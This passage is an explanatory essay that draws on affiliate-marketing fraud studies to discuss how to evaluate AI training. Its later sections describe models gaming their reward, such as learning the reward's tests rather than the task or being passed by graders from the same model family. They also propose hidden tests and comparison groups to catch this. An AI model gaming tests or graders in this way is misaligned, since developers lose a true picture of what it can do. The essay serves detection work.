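An inspector may be able to find cheats but have a reason not to. Edelman and Brandi compared three kinds of managers who decide which affiliates a merchant accepts. Some merchants use their own staff, who usually earn a salary but see little data about affiliates. Others hire an independent specialist, who can compare an affiliate's behaviour across several clients. Others pay the affiliate network to do it. The network has the best data, because it records what every affiliate does for every merchant, but also earns the most from letting cheats stay.

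For example, if a network charges 30 per cent of commissions for tracking and 20 per cent for management, it earns 50 cents on each extra dollar of commission it lets a cheat collect. An independent manager who charges only the 20 per cent management fee earns 20 cents. The network can also lose fees from dozens or hundreds of merchants if it expels the cheat altogether. In-house staff can also have a reason to tolerate fraud. Chief Marketer quotes Edelman's example of a manager whose bonus depends on the programme's growth. If the programme grew by 10 per cent and the manager removes the 10 per cent that was fraud, the manager loses the bonus.

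In February and March 2012, Edelman and Brandi looked for cheats targeting 4,523 merchants at the three largest American networks. Their software loaded more than two million pages in ordinary browsers, some with adware or loyalty software installed. It recorded 18,264 cases of cheating, affecting 2,446 of the merchants. The researchers used the contact address given to affiliates to work out who managed each programme. They found that 1,742 were run in-house, 672 by independent managers and 385 by networks, and left 38 per cent unclassified.

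The table shows how the number of cases compares with that for in-house programmes, after adjusting for the merchant's popularity, type of business, network and payments per click. The percentages come from the study's coefficients, interpreted in the usual way for this kind of statistical model.

| Practice | Run by the network | Run by an independent manager |
|---|---|---|
| Adware (clear violation) | 31% fewer | 12% more* |
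| Cookie stuffing (clear violation) | 24% fewer* | 44% fewer |
| Typosquatting (borderline) | 40% more | 17% more* |
| Loyalty software (borderline) | 1% fewer* | 1% more* |

(An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be chance.)

Edelman and Brandi conclude that outside specialists are better at excluding clear violators and in-house staff are better at borderline cases. The claim about in-house staff has more support, although it rests on typosquatting and on the comparison with networks. As for clear violators, networks did better on adware and independent managers did better on cookie stuffing, but neither group clearly beat in-house staff when the researchers combined the two practices and used all the adjustments.

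The pattern still makes sense, because networks have a reason to remove obvious fraud. A merchant who finds it may leave, as eBay left Commission Junction after seven years. Merchants are less likely to leave over typosquatting, because the industry disagrees about whether it is wrong. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) also uses an economic model to argue that advertising networks have good reason to fight fraud aggressively. The two works may be compatible if competition pushes networks to fight only the fraud that merchants can see.

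Unlike an affiliate network, a language model that grades another model earns no commission. But if the policy and the grader come from the same family, the grader may accept the policy's errors because it would make the same ones. In Gupta and Joshi's example, the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that using a different company's model may not help much.

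The experiment by Liang and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Customers did slightly worse when the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes than when a larger model did (0.12 against 0.18), but far better than with immediate ratings. So a related model was good enough when it could not see the assistant's claims. But the larger simulator also came from the Llama family, and the two simulators differed in ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much being related to the assistant mattered. A proper test would train the same assistant against related and unrelated graders of equal ability.

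The developer has incentives too. Much like the manager with a growth bonus, a team that has to release a model on time, or that reports its success in benchmark scores, has little reason to look for borderline cheats that raise the score. An outside auditor would help only if its income did not depend on a favorable finding.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

Inspecting an affiliate can show that it broke a rule, but not how many sales it caused. To measure that, advertisers need a comparison group, such as the areas where eBay switched off its search advertisements. Without one, a worthless placement can look excellent. Edelman found an example in May 2009, while visiting the website of RCN, an American internet provider. An adware program covered more than 80 per cent of the page with a pop-up list of advertisements, including one for RCN. Clicking RCN's advertisement led back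 to its own site and cost it a fee. People already on the site were more likely to sign up, so RCN's records would show a high rate of sales per click, and RCN might reasonably have bid more for the same useless traffic.

The nearest equivalent in training is a test or grader that the reward never uses. If a model's score rises on the tests that determine its reward but not on hidden ones, it has probably learned something about the tests rather than the task. Helff and colleagues exposed cheating this way with their stricter train verifier.

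A hidden test checks whether a result is real, but not what caused it. To find the cause, a developer also needs a comparison group, in this case a copy of the model that didn't get the training. Such comparisons are much easier to make than in advertising, because a developer can keep the original model, train several copies with different rewards and give them all the same questions.

Turtel and colleagues did both. Their test questions were all later than the training questions, and they compared the trained model with the original. To check whether steadier answers alone explained the improvement, they also asked the original for seven forecasts per question and took the median. This lowered its Brier score on the Metaculus questions only from 0.247 to 0.239. The trained model scored 0.179, so most of the improvement must have come from the training.

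Hidden data doesn't help if the measurement is wrong. In the small-business experiments, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from highly profitable runs. The model's error in predicting actions it had not seen fell from 0.499 to 0.273. But when it took over 24 businesses at day 60, it broke down early in 17 of them, often because of formatting errors, and never beat the original run. A held-out grader can fail in the same way, for example if it uses the same incomplete rubric as the grader that supplied the reward.

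A hidden test also becomes less reliable if a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and luck typically moves a version's test score by 2 points in either direction. The highest-scoring version will then look about 3.7 points better than average, even though the model never saw the test. In the small-business experiments, the researchers guarded against this by using one business for development and keeping another sealed for a single test at the end. Some audits likewise have to stay out of training, because once a developer has used an audited response to correct the model, that response can no longer show whether the correction worked.
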